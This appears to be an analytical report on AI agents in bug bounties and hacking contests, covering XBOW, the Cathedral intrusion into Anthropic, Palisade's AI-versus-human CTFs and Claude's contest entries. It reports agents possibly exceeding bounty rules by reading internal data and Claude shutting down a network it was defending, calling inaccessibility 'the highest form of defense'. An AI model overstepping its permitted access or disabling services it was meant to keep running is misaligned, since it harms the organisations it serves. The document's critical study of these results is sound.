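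XBOW's record gives this objection some support. Most of its 303 triaged reports, so at least 152, went to VDPs. Those reports would have earned more than 1,000 points unless the programs were Essential ones. XBOW's much better results with Walt Disney than with AT&T may also support the objection. A commenter pointed out that Disney pays no bounties, while AT&T pays up to $5,000, so paid hunters may already have found most of AT&T's easier flaws. But the two programs also have different rules, and another commenter said Snapchat never marks a report as invalid, so acceptance rates partly reflect each program's policies.

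The points system only partly corrects for this. A paid report earns 17 to 57 points and an unpaid one earns 7, so a hunter who works only on VDPs needs many more finds to keep up. Among paid programs, however, the comparison with each program's own mean removes most of the advantage of working on targets that pay well.

XBOW's staff mostly answered a different criticism. Dolan-Gavitt said the reports came with working proof, which helps show that the flaws were real but not that they were hard to find. XBOW's severity ratings are more relevant, but many were for reports that programs had not accepted. Waisman treated the ranking as proof that AI can match human researchers. A leaderboard cannot show this, because it compares the totals of hunters who chose different targets and spent different amounts of time and money on them.

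The first commenter also made the best case for taking the result seriously. Companies have many easy flaws that top researchers do not want to look for, and consulting firms cannot cover them all. A tool that finds them cheaply with few false alarms would be valuable even if it never found anything difficult. XBOW's rank is reasonable evidence that it can find such flaws with few false alarms, but not that it can do so cheaply, since its bounties brought in less than it cost to run.

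Other rankings would have treated XBOW's reports differently. Bugcrowd, a rival platform, ranks researchers on their work in paid programs, so it would exclude VDP reports. Intigriti's *Leaderboard reputation and streak* describes a separate measure, the "streak", which is the highest severity among a researcher's accepted or duplicate reports in the past 90 days, so accumulating minor finds does not raise it. HackerOne also has a board that counts only reputation from high and critical finds. Its newer *Hacker Milestone Rewards Program*, which gives prizes such as software licences, awards 3 points for a low-severity flaw and 15 for a medium one.

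### Company accounts and the rules for AI

HackerOne has since accepted one of the critics' complaints, acknowledging in *Researcher Business Accounts* that its leaderboards used to compare individuals directly with teams and organisations, which could be unfair or unclear. A company now has a single account labelled "Business", and the leaderboard shows only individuals unless the user changes a filter. A company in XBOW's position could still lead the list of businesses, but it would no longer appear above individual hunters by default.

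The labels separate companies from individuals regardless of how much they use AI, so a firm of human testers counts as a business and a person working alone with a dozen agents counts as an individual. HackerOne has described the change as distinguishing individual researchers from "AI-powered collectives". But it has no separate registration for AI agents, so the rankings cannot show how many autonomous systems are competing or how well they do as a group. The rules still require a person to confirm each automated find before submission, so even an account that relies almost entirely on agents should involve some human work.

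The accompanying contract, HackerOne's *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026), took effect on 11 May 2026. Companies must identify themselves, list the people who use the account and have its owners' identities checked every year. Users may not send extra reports to the same program through other accounts. Three further rules matter especially to companies that build hacking agents:

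- They may not extract data or reports from the platform to train or improve AI models without permission.
- They may not enter confidential information from the platform, including details of flaws and login credentials, into another company's AI tools unless HackerOne or the customer allows it.
- They need written approval to use HackerOne's branding in a press release, or to name a customer and publicise their part in its program.

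The second rule could cause problems for an agent that runs on another developer's model. For example, XBOW sometimes gave login details to its system, and a company that received them through HackerOne would now need permission to pass them to an outside model. The publicity rule may also make future claims harder to check. XBOW's announcement contained errors, but readers could find them using the outcome counts it included.

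### Programs that tightened or closed

Individual programs have had to deal with convincing reports, written by language models, of flaws that do not exist. Checking such a report can take far longer than producing it. Several people in the Hacker News discussion feared that automated hunters would overwhelm the staff who check reports. One blamed XBOW's thousand reports for a manual report's weeks-long wait, but gave no evidence of a connection. Another suggested a $100 submission fee, refundable when the hunter supplies a working exploit. Others replied that programs were getting terrible reports long before AI, which is one reason companies pay HackerOne to sort them.

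Reputation offers some protection against bad reports, because HackerOne limits how many reports an account can file over a set period when its total drops. A new account with 100 points would reach zero after 20 reports closed as not applicable. After that, the account loses no more points for bad reports, and only the submission limit restrains the sender. Reports closed as informative do not lower the total, however much staff time they take.

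Programs can penalize poor AI reports more heavily by choosing a harsher outcome. In the bounty rules it published on 7 May 2026, Anthropic reserves the right to close false or merely theoretical reports from scanners or AI as "Not Applicable", which takes 5 points from the sender. The rules allow AI-written reports, but the hunter must validate every flaw and include a working proof of concept. XBOW set itself much the same standard with its validators.

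Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the project would stop paying for reports at the end of January. Curl is a free program that transfers data and is built into a vast number of devices. Stenberg wrote that fewer than one in twenty of the reports from 2025 had described a real vulnerability, and he hoped that ending the payments would remove the incentive to send bad ones. The reports came from people as well as AI, so the figure is not an error rate for AI. By comparison, programs had accepted 49% of the XBOW reports they had decided on. The two figures cover different software and define success differently, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that checking reports before submission matters a great deal.

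### The Cathedral case

Anthropic's bounty program became the subject of a public dispute in October 2026. Cathedral, a security start-up, reported that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Four former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency founded the company, which investors have valued at $1.4 billion. The Washington Post reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report and published the story on 26 October (Yildirim, 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*).

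Cathedral and Anthropic broadly agree on what happened. The agents got in through flaws in other companies' business software, which Anthropic used for tasks such as sales and administration. According to Cathedral, they reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, including some about advanced AI models. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems. The exposed data included business contacts at customers and partners, and some basic user account records. Anthropic said the researchers had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, its source code or its model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model.

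Cathedral presented the result as a warning to every American company, arguing that weaknesses in ordinary office software can compromise even the most advanced organisations. Its draft described a serious mismatch between new methods of attack and the defences around the country's most vulnerable technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security. An Anthropic representative quoted in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) said that the company's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company had cut off access the same day.

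凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the Post's reporting, includes an outside opinion from Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition. Stamos read the draft at the newspaper's invitation and concluded that the researchers had found a significant problem. He said the risk from connected outside software is common and hard to manage, but that Anthropic could have handled it better. His opinion supports Cathedral on the importance of the flaws but doesn't settle the argument about national security.

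Anthropic said that Cathedral had spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the outside products. If so, the 12-hour figure covers only the successful part of a longer effort. It is also unclear how much the researchers steered their agents, including whether a person decided to change targets. The case is good evidence that agents can help a small team get into a well-funded company's business systems, but it provides no success rate and no clear measure of autonomy.

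In the second dispute, Anthropic accused Cathedral of not fully following the bounty rules and of not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good research practice. Anthropic's rules of May 2026 tell researchers to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists, and to avoid reading or acquiring data. Anyone who comes across data by accident must say so in the report and may not keep it.

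People can honestly disagree about how these rules apply, because a researcher who wants to show that a flaw is serious has a reason to find out what it exposes. Agents make the limit harder to keep to, since they can open many files before anyone has reviewed the first. A complete log would show what they opened, but people could still disagree about how much of it was necessary.

Both companies also had interests at stake. Cathedral sells AI security tools to government and business, and a Trump administration official told the Post that three federal agencies had recently signed contracts with it. Anthropic had reason to play down an intrusion into its own systems. The bounty probably mattered little. Under the May rules, a flaw that another company fixes with Anthropic's coordination earns a discretionary $100, so neither the payment nor a leaderboard place would have reflected how important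 either company considered the find.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic disabled the affected business software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it. Many other organisations have fallen behind with repairs. In HackerOne's platform data, submissions rose by 76% while unresolved critical flaws grew 25-fold. The figures do not separate AI reports from others, and growth from a small starting number can look dramatic, but they suggest that fixing flaws has become more of a bottleneck than finding them.

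Anthropic uses Claude to look for vulnerabilities in other people's software and keeps a public ledger of the results. The security firm VulnCheck published a critical review of the ledger, which Infosecurity Magazine covered in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the 5,083 had a recorded fix.

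That percentage may understate how many flaws maintainers eventually fix, because some of the reports were probably recent and a ledger can lag behind actual repairs. Maintainers may also decide that some of the reported flaws do not need fixing. Even so, someone has to reproduce each reported problem, write a repair, check that it breaks nothing else and release a new version. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and finding flaws faster does not give them more time. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* acknowledges that the pace and scale of AI discovery make the disclosure process unusually difficult.

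The Internet Bug Bounty, a HackerOne program that paid for flaws in open-source software, stopped taking new submissions in March 2026. HackerOne said AI-assisted research had changed the balance between how many flaws were found and how many maintainers could fix. Curl's payments had attracted too many false reports, but in this program even valid reports had become hard to handle.

A backlog also changes what a bounty hunter can earn. In its May rules, Anthropic said it was working on a broad fix for one group of flaws in Claude Code, its programming tool, that let commands run without the user's permission. The company still welcomed reports of these flaws but said it would probably close them as duplicates if the fix would cover them. Because Anthropic pays only for the first report of a flaw, a hunter could find a real, unfixed flaw of this kind and receive no bounty.

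## Palisade Research's two open contests between AI and human teams

In March 2025 Palisade Research compared AI agents with people in a capture-the-flag contest, where everyone gets the same problems, unlike in a bug-bounty program. Palisade ran the contest, AI vs. Humans, with Hack The Box, a company that offers hacking exercises and competitions. Palisade also opened an AI track in Cyber Apocalypse, a much larger Hack The Box event. Outside teams built the agents for both contests.

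### Two tests that understated the models

Petrov and Volkov argue that earlier tests understated models' abilities. They cite two fixed test suites on which other researchers soon got far higher scores than the original testers had.

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) is a suite of tests that Meta published in April 2024. In some of the tests, a model received the source code of a small program and had to find an input that would exploit or crash it. The model had to reply with only the input, so it could not write out its reasoning or run the program. The best scores were 5% on buffer overflows, in which too much input spills into neighbouring memory, and 24% on a harder group of memory flaws.

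Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, reran these tests with a harness called Naptime, which let the model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. With up to 20 attempts per problem, the best scores rose to 100% and 76%.

Most of the improvement on buffer overflows came from the harness. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 2% with one attempt and 20% with twenty in the original format, but 71% with one attempt in Naptime. The gain on the harder group was less impressive. GPT-4 Turbo scored 76% there, but some of the programs had an easy crash that the test's designers had not intended. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, the score fell to 55%. With only one attempt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 32%.

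The other suite, InterCode-CTF, has 100 problems from the practice platform picoCTF. In 2023 its creators reported that GPT-4 had solved 40 of them. Palisade's own agent later solved 81 of the 85 usable problems. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes fairly simple changes to the harness. The team installed tools the model had tried to use, showed it the full record of its earlier commands, had it write down a thought before each new one, and raised the limit from 10 commands to 30. A stronger model, o1-preview, drew up a plan partway through.

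Comparing 40% with 95% exaggerates the effect of the harness, because the later agent used newer models and had up to five attempts at each problem. A fairer comparison uses only GPT-4o, which solved 26 of the 85 problems in the original harness with one attempt and 43 with ten. In Palisade's harness, with GPT-4o also doing the planning, it solved 79 with up to five attempts. Petrov and Volkov mistakenly attribute the original 40% to GPT-4o instead of GPT-4. Correcting this helps their argument, since GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4 in the original harness.

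Contamination may also have raised the score. An agent built on an older model sometimes submitted flags that belonged to other problems. When Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit flags without solving the problems, it got nine right, although seven of those problems were probably easy enough to answer immediately. They concluded that the training data probably included part of the suite.

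### AI vs. Humans

The contest began on 14 March 2025 and ran for 48 hours. It used the jeopardy format, with 20 problems in cryptography and reverse engineering. Teams could solve all of them without connecting to a remote server, so AI teams could enter without rebuilding their harnesses. CTFtime, a website that tracks and rates contests, lists a prize pool of $7,500, open to both human and AI teams.

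Petrov and Volkov count seven AI agents, four of which solved 19 of the 20 problems. No agent solved the remaining one. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) counts eight AI teams, five of which solved 19 problems and one of which solved 18. The two organisers do not explain the difference, but in both counts more than half of the AI entries missed only one problem.

The best AI team was CAI, an open-source system from Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that works on the security of robots. Its developers report in *CAI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) that it submitted its last flag 30 minutes before the next AI team and won $750. It was also the first entrant, AI or human, to solve a problem called ThreeKeys, four minutes ahead of a human team. The developers stopped it after three hours, when it was sixth overall.

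CAI then dropped down the table as human teams solved the problem it had missed. Hack The Box lists it as finishing 20th, while *Cybersecurity AI*, a later paper by its developers (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025), gives 21st. Nineteen human teams solved all 20 problems, so a team that solved 19 could finish no higher than 20th. CAI therefore finished at or very near the top of the teams that missed a problem. Anthropic's entry, Claude, also solved 19 but started 32 minutes late and finished 30th.

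Hack The Box called the AI entrants autonomous. CAI's developers describe a "mostly autonomous setup" with minimal human supervision but do not say what the supervisors did, so their result may include some human help with the problems.

The problem that no agent solved also had the lowest solve rate among human teams, about 14%, according to Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025). Hack The Box guessed that the problem required players to inspect a program while it was running, or to untangle heavily disguised code, but had not confirmed either explanation. The first guess is weak because an agent with a command line isn't limited to reading code. It can run a program and examine its memory, as people do.

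### Cyber Apocalypse

Cyber Apocalypse 2025 was much harder for the agents. It had 62 problems in 11 categories, with 77 flags in total, and drew 18,369 people in 8,129 teams. Four AI teams entered. CAI again did best among them, finishing 859th with 30 flags. It solved 20 problems, or 32%, down from 95% in AI vs. Humans.

Many of the new problems required teams to connect to a remote machine and work on it. Most of the AI teams had built their harnesses to work with files on a local computer, so they were at a disadvantage regardless of how hard the problems were.

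CAI had another handicap, which Petrov and Volkov do not mention. Its developers stopped it after three hours, as they had in the earlier contest, and by their account the event lasted 72 hours. It was 22nd when they stopped it and fell to 859th while idle. The earlier rank overstates its performance, because an agent can start on many problems in the first minutes while human teams are still joining. CAI might have found more flags with more time, so 859th is probably too low.

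CAI might still have struggled with the longer problems. In a separate week of practice on Hack The Box, it was quicker than the fastest human on 15 of 18 individual problems but on only one of 11 "machines", which are whole computers that a player must break into through a series of steps. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that it had trouble with attacks in which each step depends on the one before.

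### How many teams the agents beat

Different accounts put the size of AI vs. Humans at about 150, 161 or 400 teams. The largest figure comes from the 403 teams that registered, of which only 158 solved at least one problem. If seven or eight of those 158 were AI teams, that leaves about 150, which matches the number of active human teams that Hack The Box reports. Anthropic's total of 161 and the 163 in the CAI developers' later paper are probably slightly different counts of the same active group.

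The choice of total changes how good the agents' ranks look. The table uses 20th for CAI's place in AI vs. Humans.

| Contest | Teams counted | Total | CAI's place | Position in the field |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI vs. Humans | All registered | 403 | 20th | Top 5.0% |
| AI vs. Humans | Solved at least one problem | 158 | 20th | Top 12.7% |
| Cyber Apocalypse | All registered | 8,129 | 859th | Top 10.6% |
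| Cyber Apocalypse | Solved at least one problem | 3,994 | 859th | Top 21.5% |

Petrov and Volkov summarise the results as top 5% and top 10%. These figures are for all registered teams, and the second is rounded in CAI's favour. More than half of the registered teams in each contest solved nothing, and many may never have tried. The comparison with active teams is more informative, although those include teams that solved one easy problem and left.

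### Five hundred hours and seventeen

The AI teams put very different amounts of work into their harnesses. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* reports that CAI's developers spent about 500 hours on a custom system. Another entrant, Imperturbable, spent 17 hours refining the instructions for two existing agents, Claude Code and EnIGMA. EnIGMA is a research agent with tools for using interactive programs such as debuggers.

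AI vs. Humans could not show how much the additional 483 hours helped. Several agents solved 19 of the 20 problems and none solved the last, so those agents differed mainly in speed, and a better harness had almost no room to raise the score. In a later paper, the CAI developers interpret the cluster of scores as a sign that agents had reached a ceiling on standard jeopardy problems, but a set of 20 mostly easy problems would produce the same cluster.

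The cluster suggests that more than one design could get good results from the models of early 2025. Turtayev and colleagues had found something similar on InterCode-CTF. When they removed a single feature from their harness, the agent still solved at least 73 of the 85 problems, and with a much smaller model it still solved 71. If most sensible designs work about equally well on easy problems, an evaluator can learn a good deal from a few weeks of modest effort. Harder problems might reveal larger differences between designs.

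Cyber Apocalypse was a better test of this, and the most elaborate system, CAI, did come first among the AI teams there. But with only four entrants, the result could be due to CAI's harness, its developers' experience or its readiness for problems on remote machines. The developers say that upgrades between the two contests improved CAI, citing its 30 flags in three hours, up from 19. But AI vs. Humans had only 20 flags to find, and the problems were different, so the increase does not show that the upgrades worked.

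Not all of the 500 hours went into the contests. CAI is a general framework that its developers also tried on bug-bounty programs, which would have required most of the same software.

### Estimating the human time that an agent can match

A team's rank depends on who else entered, so Petrov and Volkov also wanted to measure how hard a problem could be before the agents failed. They used the 50% time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. METR normally has to pay people to attempt its tasks to find out how long they take, but a contest provides those times for free.

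The calculation for Cyber Apocalypse has four steps:

1. Take a reference group of human teams. The graph that The Decoder reproduces uses the top 1%, which would be 81 of the registered teams or 40 of the active ones.
2. Find the group's median solving time for each problem. If three teams took 20, 30 and 70 minutes, for example, the problem counts as a 30-minute problem.
3. Record whether AI solved the problem.
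4. Fit a falling S-shaped curve to the results, with human time on a logarithmic scale, and find the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve can be written as

P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where P(t) is the chance that AI solves a problem that takes people time t, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as problems get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1 ÷ 2. On the graph this happens at about 1.3 hours, or 78 minutes, which Petrov and Volkov describe as about one hour. AI vs. Humans could not have produced a useful curve, because the agents failed on only one problem.

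Petrov and Volkov write that agents can "reliably" solve problems that need an hour or less of human effort, but "reliably" is too strong for a 50% horizon. If b were 1, an agent would solve 57% of one-hour problems and would reach an 80% success rate only on problems that take people about 20 minutes. If the curve were steeper, with b at 2, those figures would be 63% and 39 minutes.

#### Whose hour is it?

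Petrov and Volkov's summary attributes the hour to a median contest participant, but the graph uses the median time of the top 1% of teams, a very different group. If an ordinary participant took three times as long as a top team on every problem, the curve would move to the right without changing shape, and the horizon would rise from 78 minutes to 234, nearly four hours. The 78-minute figure would then seriously understate how much ordinary human work the agents could replace.

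A horizon for ordinary participants would be difficult to measure, however, because the contest records solving times only for teams that succeed. Nearly every team may solve an easy problem, but only the strongest solve a hard one, so the median time for the hard problem would understate how long it takes most people. Using the top 1% throughout reduces this distortion because those teams solve more of the problems.

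The top 1% were teams of up to 20 members, so an hour on the clock might mean one person's hour or several people's work on the same problem. Even these teams were not necessarily experts. scotsec's *HackTheBox Cyber Apocalypse 2025*, a participant's blog post, describes a team of nine that finished 115th in its first contest, not far outside the top 81.

#### When does the clock start?

A scoreboard records when a team submits a flag, but not when the team started working on the problem. Solving time measured from a problem's release includes meals, sleep and hours spent on other problems. Measuring from when the team first opens the files leaves out the initial wait, but can still include time spent on other things, because a team may open every problem at the beginning and return to most of them later.

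The CAI developers' practice results show how badly this can distort a comparison. They compared CAI with the first person to solve each of 18 problems and calculated that CAI was 346 times faster overall. One of the problems, SpookyPass, is rated "very easy", yet the human time is four days and 19 hours, compared with 19 seconds for CAI. It is unlikely that anyone worked on it for that long. SpookyPass and two other very easy problems, each with a human time of more than two days, account for 95% of the total human time. Without those three, CAI is about 20 times faster.

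A later Palisade paper, *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025), times human teams from the moment a problem is published. On a cryptography problem called Empties, the median team took five hours and 52 minutes, the fastest team took 25 minutes, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro took 35 minutes. The model was thus about ten times as fast as the median team but slower than the fastest. Some of the gap between the two human times is due to skill, and some is probably time that the median team spent on other things.

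If every human time is twice as long as the real work, the horizon is also twice as long as it should be. Other features of Cyber Apocalypse push the estimate down, since a problem counts as too hard for AI even if the agents failed because they could not connect to a remote machine or because their developers had switched them off. With errors in both directions, about an hour is a reasonable rough estimate for the agents of early 2025, but the difference between 60 and 78 minutes means very little.

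### Easy problems, casual players and fast humans

CTFtime describes the problems in AI vs. Humans as "Very Easy to Medium", and SiliconANGLE (2025) puts them at the lower end of Hack The Box's difficulty scale. CTFtime also gave the event a weight of zero in its world rankings, so the best teams could not improve their standing by entering. A score of 19 out of 20 on such problems shows broad competence at basic and intermediate tasks but is little evidence of ability on difficult ones.

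Cyber Apocalypse is Palisade's best answer to this objection, since it had harder problems in more categories. But the leading agent's success rate fell by two-thirds there, which partly supports the objection.

The human baseline is also open to criticism. Most entrants in both events were probably there to learn or have fun, and many did not stay long, so an agent that beats the typical registered team is not necessarily an expert. Petrov and Volkov partly address this by comparing the top teams. In AI vs. Humans, the top three agents solved problems at about the same median pace as the top ten human teams. Some members of those human teams had years of contest experience, and one had played for several internationally ranked teams.

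If anything, this comparison is favourable to the agents, since the ten human teams were the top 7% of about 150, while the three agents were nearly half of the AI field of seven. It also shows no clear lead in speed for the agents over good players, even though the problems suited the agents and they could run many copies at once. A human team of two finished second. The Decoder's headline claim that AI agents "outperform human teams" is true of most teams in these contests but not of the best ones.

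Reworr and colleagues at Palisade later entered GPT-5 in three harder contests that other organisers ran in 2025. In the qualifying round of ASIS CTF, one of the year's most highly rated events, it finished 25th of the 368 active teams (those that solved at least one challenge), ahead of 93% of them. It beat about 90% of active teams in each of the other two. For these contests, Palisade counted only active teams; counting all 715 registered teams at ASIS would have raised the figure there to 97%.

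These results are much stronger evidence against the complaint about easy problems, though GPT-5 did not work alone. Palisade's staff pasted problems into ChatGPT or used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When ChatGPT gave a wrong solution, they showed it the error message and it corrected the mistake. This help was small, but someone had to run the solution, notice that it failed and ask again.

### The case for paying outsiders

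Petrov and Volkov propose "elicitation bounties", cash prizes for whoever gets the best performance from a model on a given task, as a complement to in-house testing. Several teams will try different designs at the same time, which reduces the risk that one evaluator's poor harness makes a model look weak. The sponsor pays for results instead of salaries. Governments and researchers could repeat the exercise as new models appear and get a fairly current picture of AI capabilities at low cost.

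The two contests show that the approach is feasible and cheap, but not that outsiders can get more out of a model than its developer can. Palisade did not give an in-house team the same problems as a control, and the closest comparison suggests that a developer can do at least as well. Anthropic's researchers solved the same 19 problems as the best outside teams, and they calculate that Claude would have come first among the AI entries if they had started it on time.

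The low price is also somewhat misleading. If CAI's developers spent 500 hours and won $750, they earned $1.50 an hour, so they presumably took part to test and publicise their own software. A sponsor can benefit from such work while companies have their own reasons to enter, but it might have to pay far more for a task that offers entrants no publicity or commercial use.

The prize also gave CAI's developers little financial reason to keep their system running once it had a lead, because they won by finishing ahead of the other AI teams. An evaluator trying to measure the most a model can do would have wanted it to run for all 48 hours of AI vs. Humans and all 72 hours of Cyber Apocalypse. Paying for each additional problem that no agent had yet solved would serve that aim better. As things stand, the contest scores are lower limits on what the models of early 2025 could achieve.

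Palisade Research's list of publications up to February 2026 includes no further hacking contests run by the group. In October 2025 it again offered outsiders money, this time through a Misalignment Bounty for clear, reproducible examples of AI agents pursuing goals that their users had not intended. It received 295 submissions and gave awards to nine. Hack The Box continued to compare AI and human teams. Its NeuroGrid contest in November 2025, covered in Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, gave human-only and AI-augmented teams the same problems.

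## Developers' entries: Claude in human competitions, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic entered Claude in seven hacking contests between February and June 2025, and returned with larger teams of agents in 2026. The entries began casually, although a model's developer should be better placed than anyone to get good results from it. Claude started late in one contest, AI vs. Humans, because the Anthropic researcher who was supposed to launch it was moving into a new apartment. Keane Lucas, who tests the hacking abilities of Anthropic's models, was in a hotel when he noticed that PicoCTF, Carnegie Mellon University's student contest, had begun. He recalled in Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025) that he pasted the first problem into Claude.ai, the company's chat website. Claude solved it once he had downloaded a tool it needed.

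Axios presents PicoCTF as the first entry. Anthropic lists an earlier one, a defence contest on 8 February, which it calls a preliminary experiment.

### Seven contests in five months

| Contest | Date (2025) | Intended for | Problems solved | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Regional CCDC, qualifier | 8 February | College teams | None set (8 hours of defence) | 10th of 28 |
| PicoCTF | 7–17 March | Mainly high-school students | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 |
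| AI vs. Humans | 14–16 March | AI teams and an open human field | 19 of 20 | 30th of 161 |
| Western Regional CCDC, final | From 28 March | College teams that had qualified | None set (16 hours of defence) | 6th of 9 |
| PlaidCTF | 4 April | Expert teams | 0 | Tied last |
| DEF CON CTF qualifier | 12–14 April | The strongest teams in the world | 0 | Not given |
| Airbnb | 24–26 June | Invited teams from technology companies | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 |

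Teams in the other five contests worked through separate problems, but in the two rounds of the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC) they defend a network. Each team takes over the network of an imaginary company and has to keep services such as its website running while security professionals, called the red team, try to break in. The defenders, or blue teams, also receive business tasks called injects. Under NCCDC's *Rules and Requirements* (2025), the contest's national rules, a team gains points for working services and completed injects, and loses them for outages and successful break-ins. A thorough report on a break-in can reduce the penalty. The blue teams do not attack one another, so this is not the attack-defence format.

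Anthropic says Claude "often" placed in the top 25%. It did so in three of the seven results: PicoCTF, AI vs. Humans (top 19%) and Airbnb (top 22%). Claude came in the top 36% of the CCDC qualifier and in the bottom half of the final. It solved nothing in PlaidCTF, or in the DEF CON qualifier a week later, which Anthropic entered without expecting to do any better.

Claude's PicoCTF percentile depends on which teams are counted. Its 297th place is in the top 2.8% of all 10,460 teams, which Anthropic and Axios round to 3%. But 3,927 of those teams solved no problems, and 297th is in the top 4.5% of the 6,533 that solved at least one. The difference is modest, and the age of the players probably matters more, since a high rank among teenagers is weak evidence of how Claude would compare with professionals. For AI vs. Humans, Anthropic used the smaller field of active teams. It could have claimed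 the top 7% by counting all 403 registered teams, so it did not consistently choose the more flattering total.

Counting only active teams removes Claude from the rankings of the hardest contests. Claude solved nothing in PlaidCTF, and neither did about 70% of the teams. It ties with those teams in the full field but has no percentile among active teams. An average of Claude's percentiles among active teams would therefore leave out its two worst results.

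The seven results also came from more than one model. Axios says that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Anthropic's most advanced available model at the time of Lucas's early entries. That fits the contests in March and April, but Anthropic released the model on 24 February 2025, so the qualifier on 8 February presumably used an older one. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 came out on 22 May, a month before Airbnb's contest. Neither Anthropic nor Axios says which model was used in each contest, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference between two results comes from the model.

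### The first hour and the two days after it

In Airbnb's contest, Claude solved 13 of the 30 problems within 60 minutes, which put it in fourth place, roughly the top 2% of teams. It solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th.

CAI also dropped in the rankings in Palisade's contests, but its developers had switched it off. Anthropic does not mention stopping Claude at Airbnb's contest, so the long flat stretch in its score probably reflects a limit on what Claude could solve, although it is unclear how hard the staff kept trying. Claude solved some problems almost immediately but could not solve most of the others. The best human teams were slower at first, but they kept solving problems they had failed to solve earlier.

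Claude was just as quick in AI vs. Humans. Axios reports that Claude solved 11 of 20 problems in ten minutes and five more in the next ten. It does not name the contest, but it must be this one. Anthropic's chart shows Claude keeping pace with the fastest human team for about the first 17 minutes. Several copies of Claude worked on different problems at once, and Anthropic suggests that one copy per problem might have been faster. Claude's speed thus depended partly on how much computing Anthropic chose to use.

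Claude's late start lowered its rank because speed broke ties. Anthropic calculated that without the 32-minute delay, Claude would have finished 22nd instead of 30th overall, and first instead of fourth among the AI teams. This correction is reasonable for judging the model, since the delay had nothing to do with its ability. However, the corrected rank does not quite match Hack The Box's table, in which CAI, another AI team, finished 20th. To be first among the AI teams, Claude would have had to finish 20th or higher. The two organisations probably ranked or counted a few teams differently.

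The entries also varied in how much people helped. In AI vs. Humans, Claude had tools to read the problem files and submit flags, and it worked on its own once the researcher had started the script. For part of PicoCTF, a researcher copied each problem into Claude.ai and discussed it with the model. Claude was slowest during this period and scored much faster once it had a machine running Kali Linux, the same operating system that raised Gemini 3 Pro's score in the comparison described earlier. Some of the gain must have come from Claude no longer having to wait for a person to relay each result.

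### Failures over eight and sixteen hours

The CCDC rounds lasted much longer than Claude could work without losing track of earlier events. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and hours of commands and results fill it many times over. Anthropic told Claude to write a summary of its progress to a file whenever it neared the limit, so that it could continue from there. This generally worked, but there were two memorable failures.

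One server in the 2025 final played an animation of an aquarium whenever anyone logged in. Lucas told Axios that a person can stop such an animation by pressing Control-C. Claude received the animation as text, screen after screen of fish drawn in keyboard characters, until it filled the context window. The harness then passed a summary to a new copy of Claude, which had no record that it was trying to log in, and Claude never got into that server.

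This was as much a fault in the harness as in the model. Limiting how much output the harness passed along might have prevented it, but nobody had thought to do so. Test designers would be unlikely to think of it either, since their problems usually test whether an agent can find a flaw, not whether it can handle decorative output such as the fish.

The second failure happened in the eight-hour qualifier, when Claude, after many summaries, stopped defending the network and began to write philosophy about it. In one status report, Claude described four systems, including a router that blocked all traffic and a website that was down, in phrases borrowed from Sartre, Heidegger and Kant. It concluded that "Inaccessibility is the highest form of defense" and ended the report with a script that only paused for a second, over and over.

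The strategy was a bigger problem than the odd text, because CCDC teams earn no points for a website that nobody can reach. One line left it to someone with physical access to restore the systems, which suggests that Claude had also locked itself out. Repeated summaries may have made the mistake permanent. If one summary recorded the lockdown as a success, the next copy of Claude would have started from that belief, without the earlier exchanges that might have corrected it.

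Anthropic says it does not entirely understand what happened. It compares the episode with an "identity crisis" that Claude had while running a small shop for about a month, and with a drift into spiritual language when two copies of Claude talked to each other at length. All three occurred in long runs. In the qualifier, the researchers had also accidentally given Claude an outdated version of the tool it used to run commands. This hindered its performance, but Anthropic does not connect it with the philosophy.

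For the final in March 2025, Claude had better tools and worked in several specialised roles, such as securing machines and responding to break-ins. Anthropic says Claude kept its services running through attacks that did more damage to the human teams, but it finished sixth of nine, so it must have lost points elsewhere, perhaps on injects. Both CCDC ranks probably overstate how well Claude did against the students. In the qualifier, the red team attacked Claude less aggressively than it attacked the students, and in the final, Claude did not have to protect the security cameras and other physical equipment that the students did.

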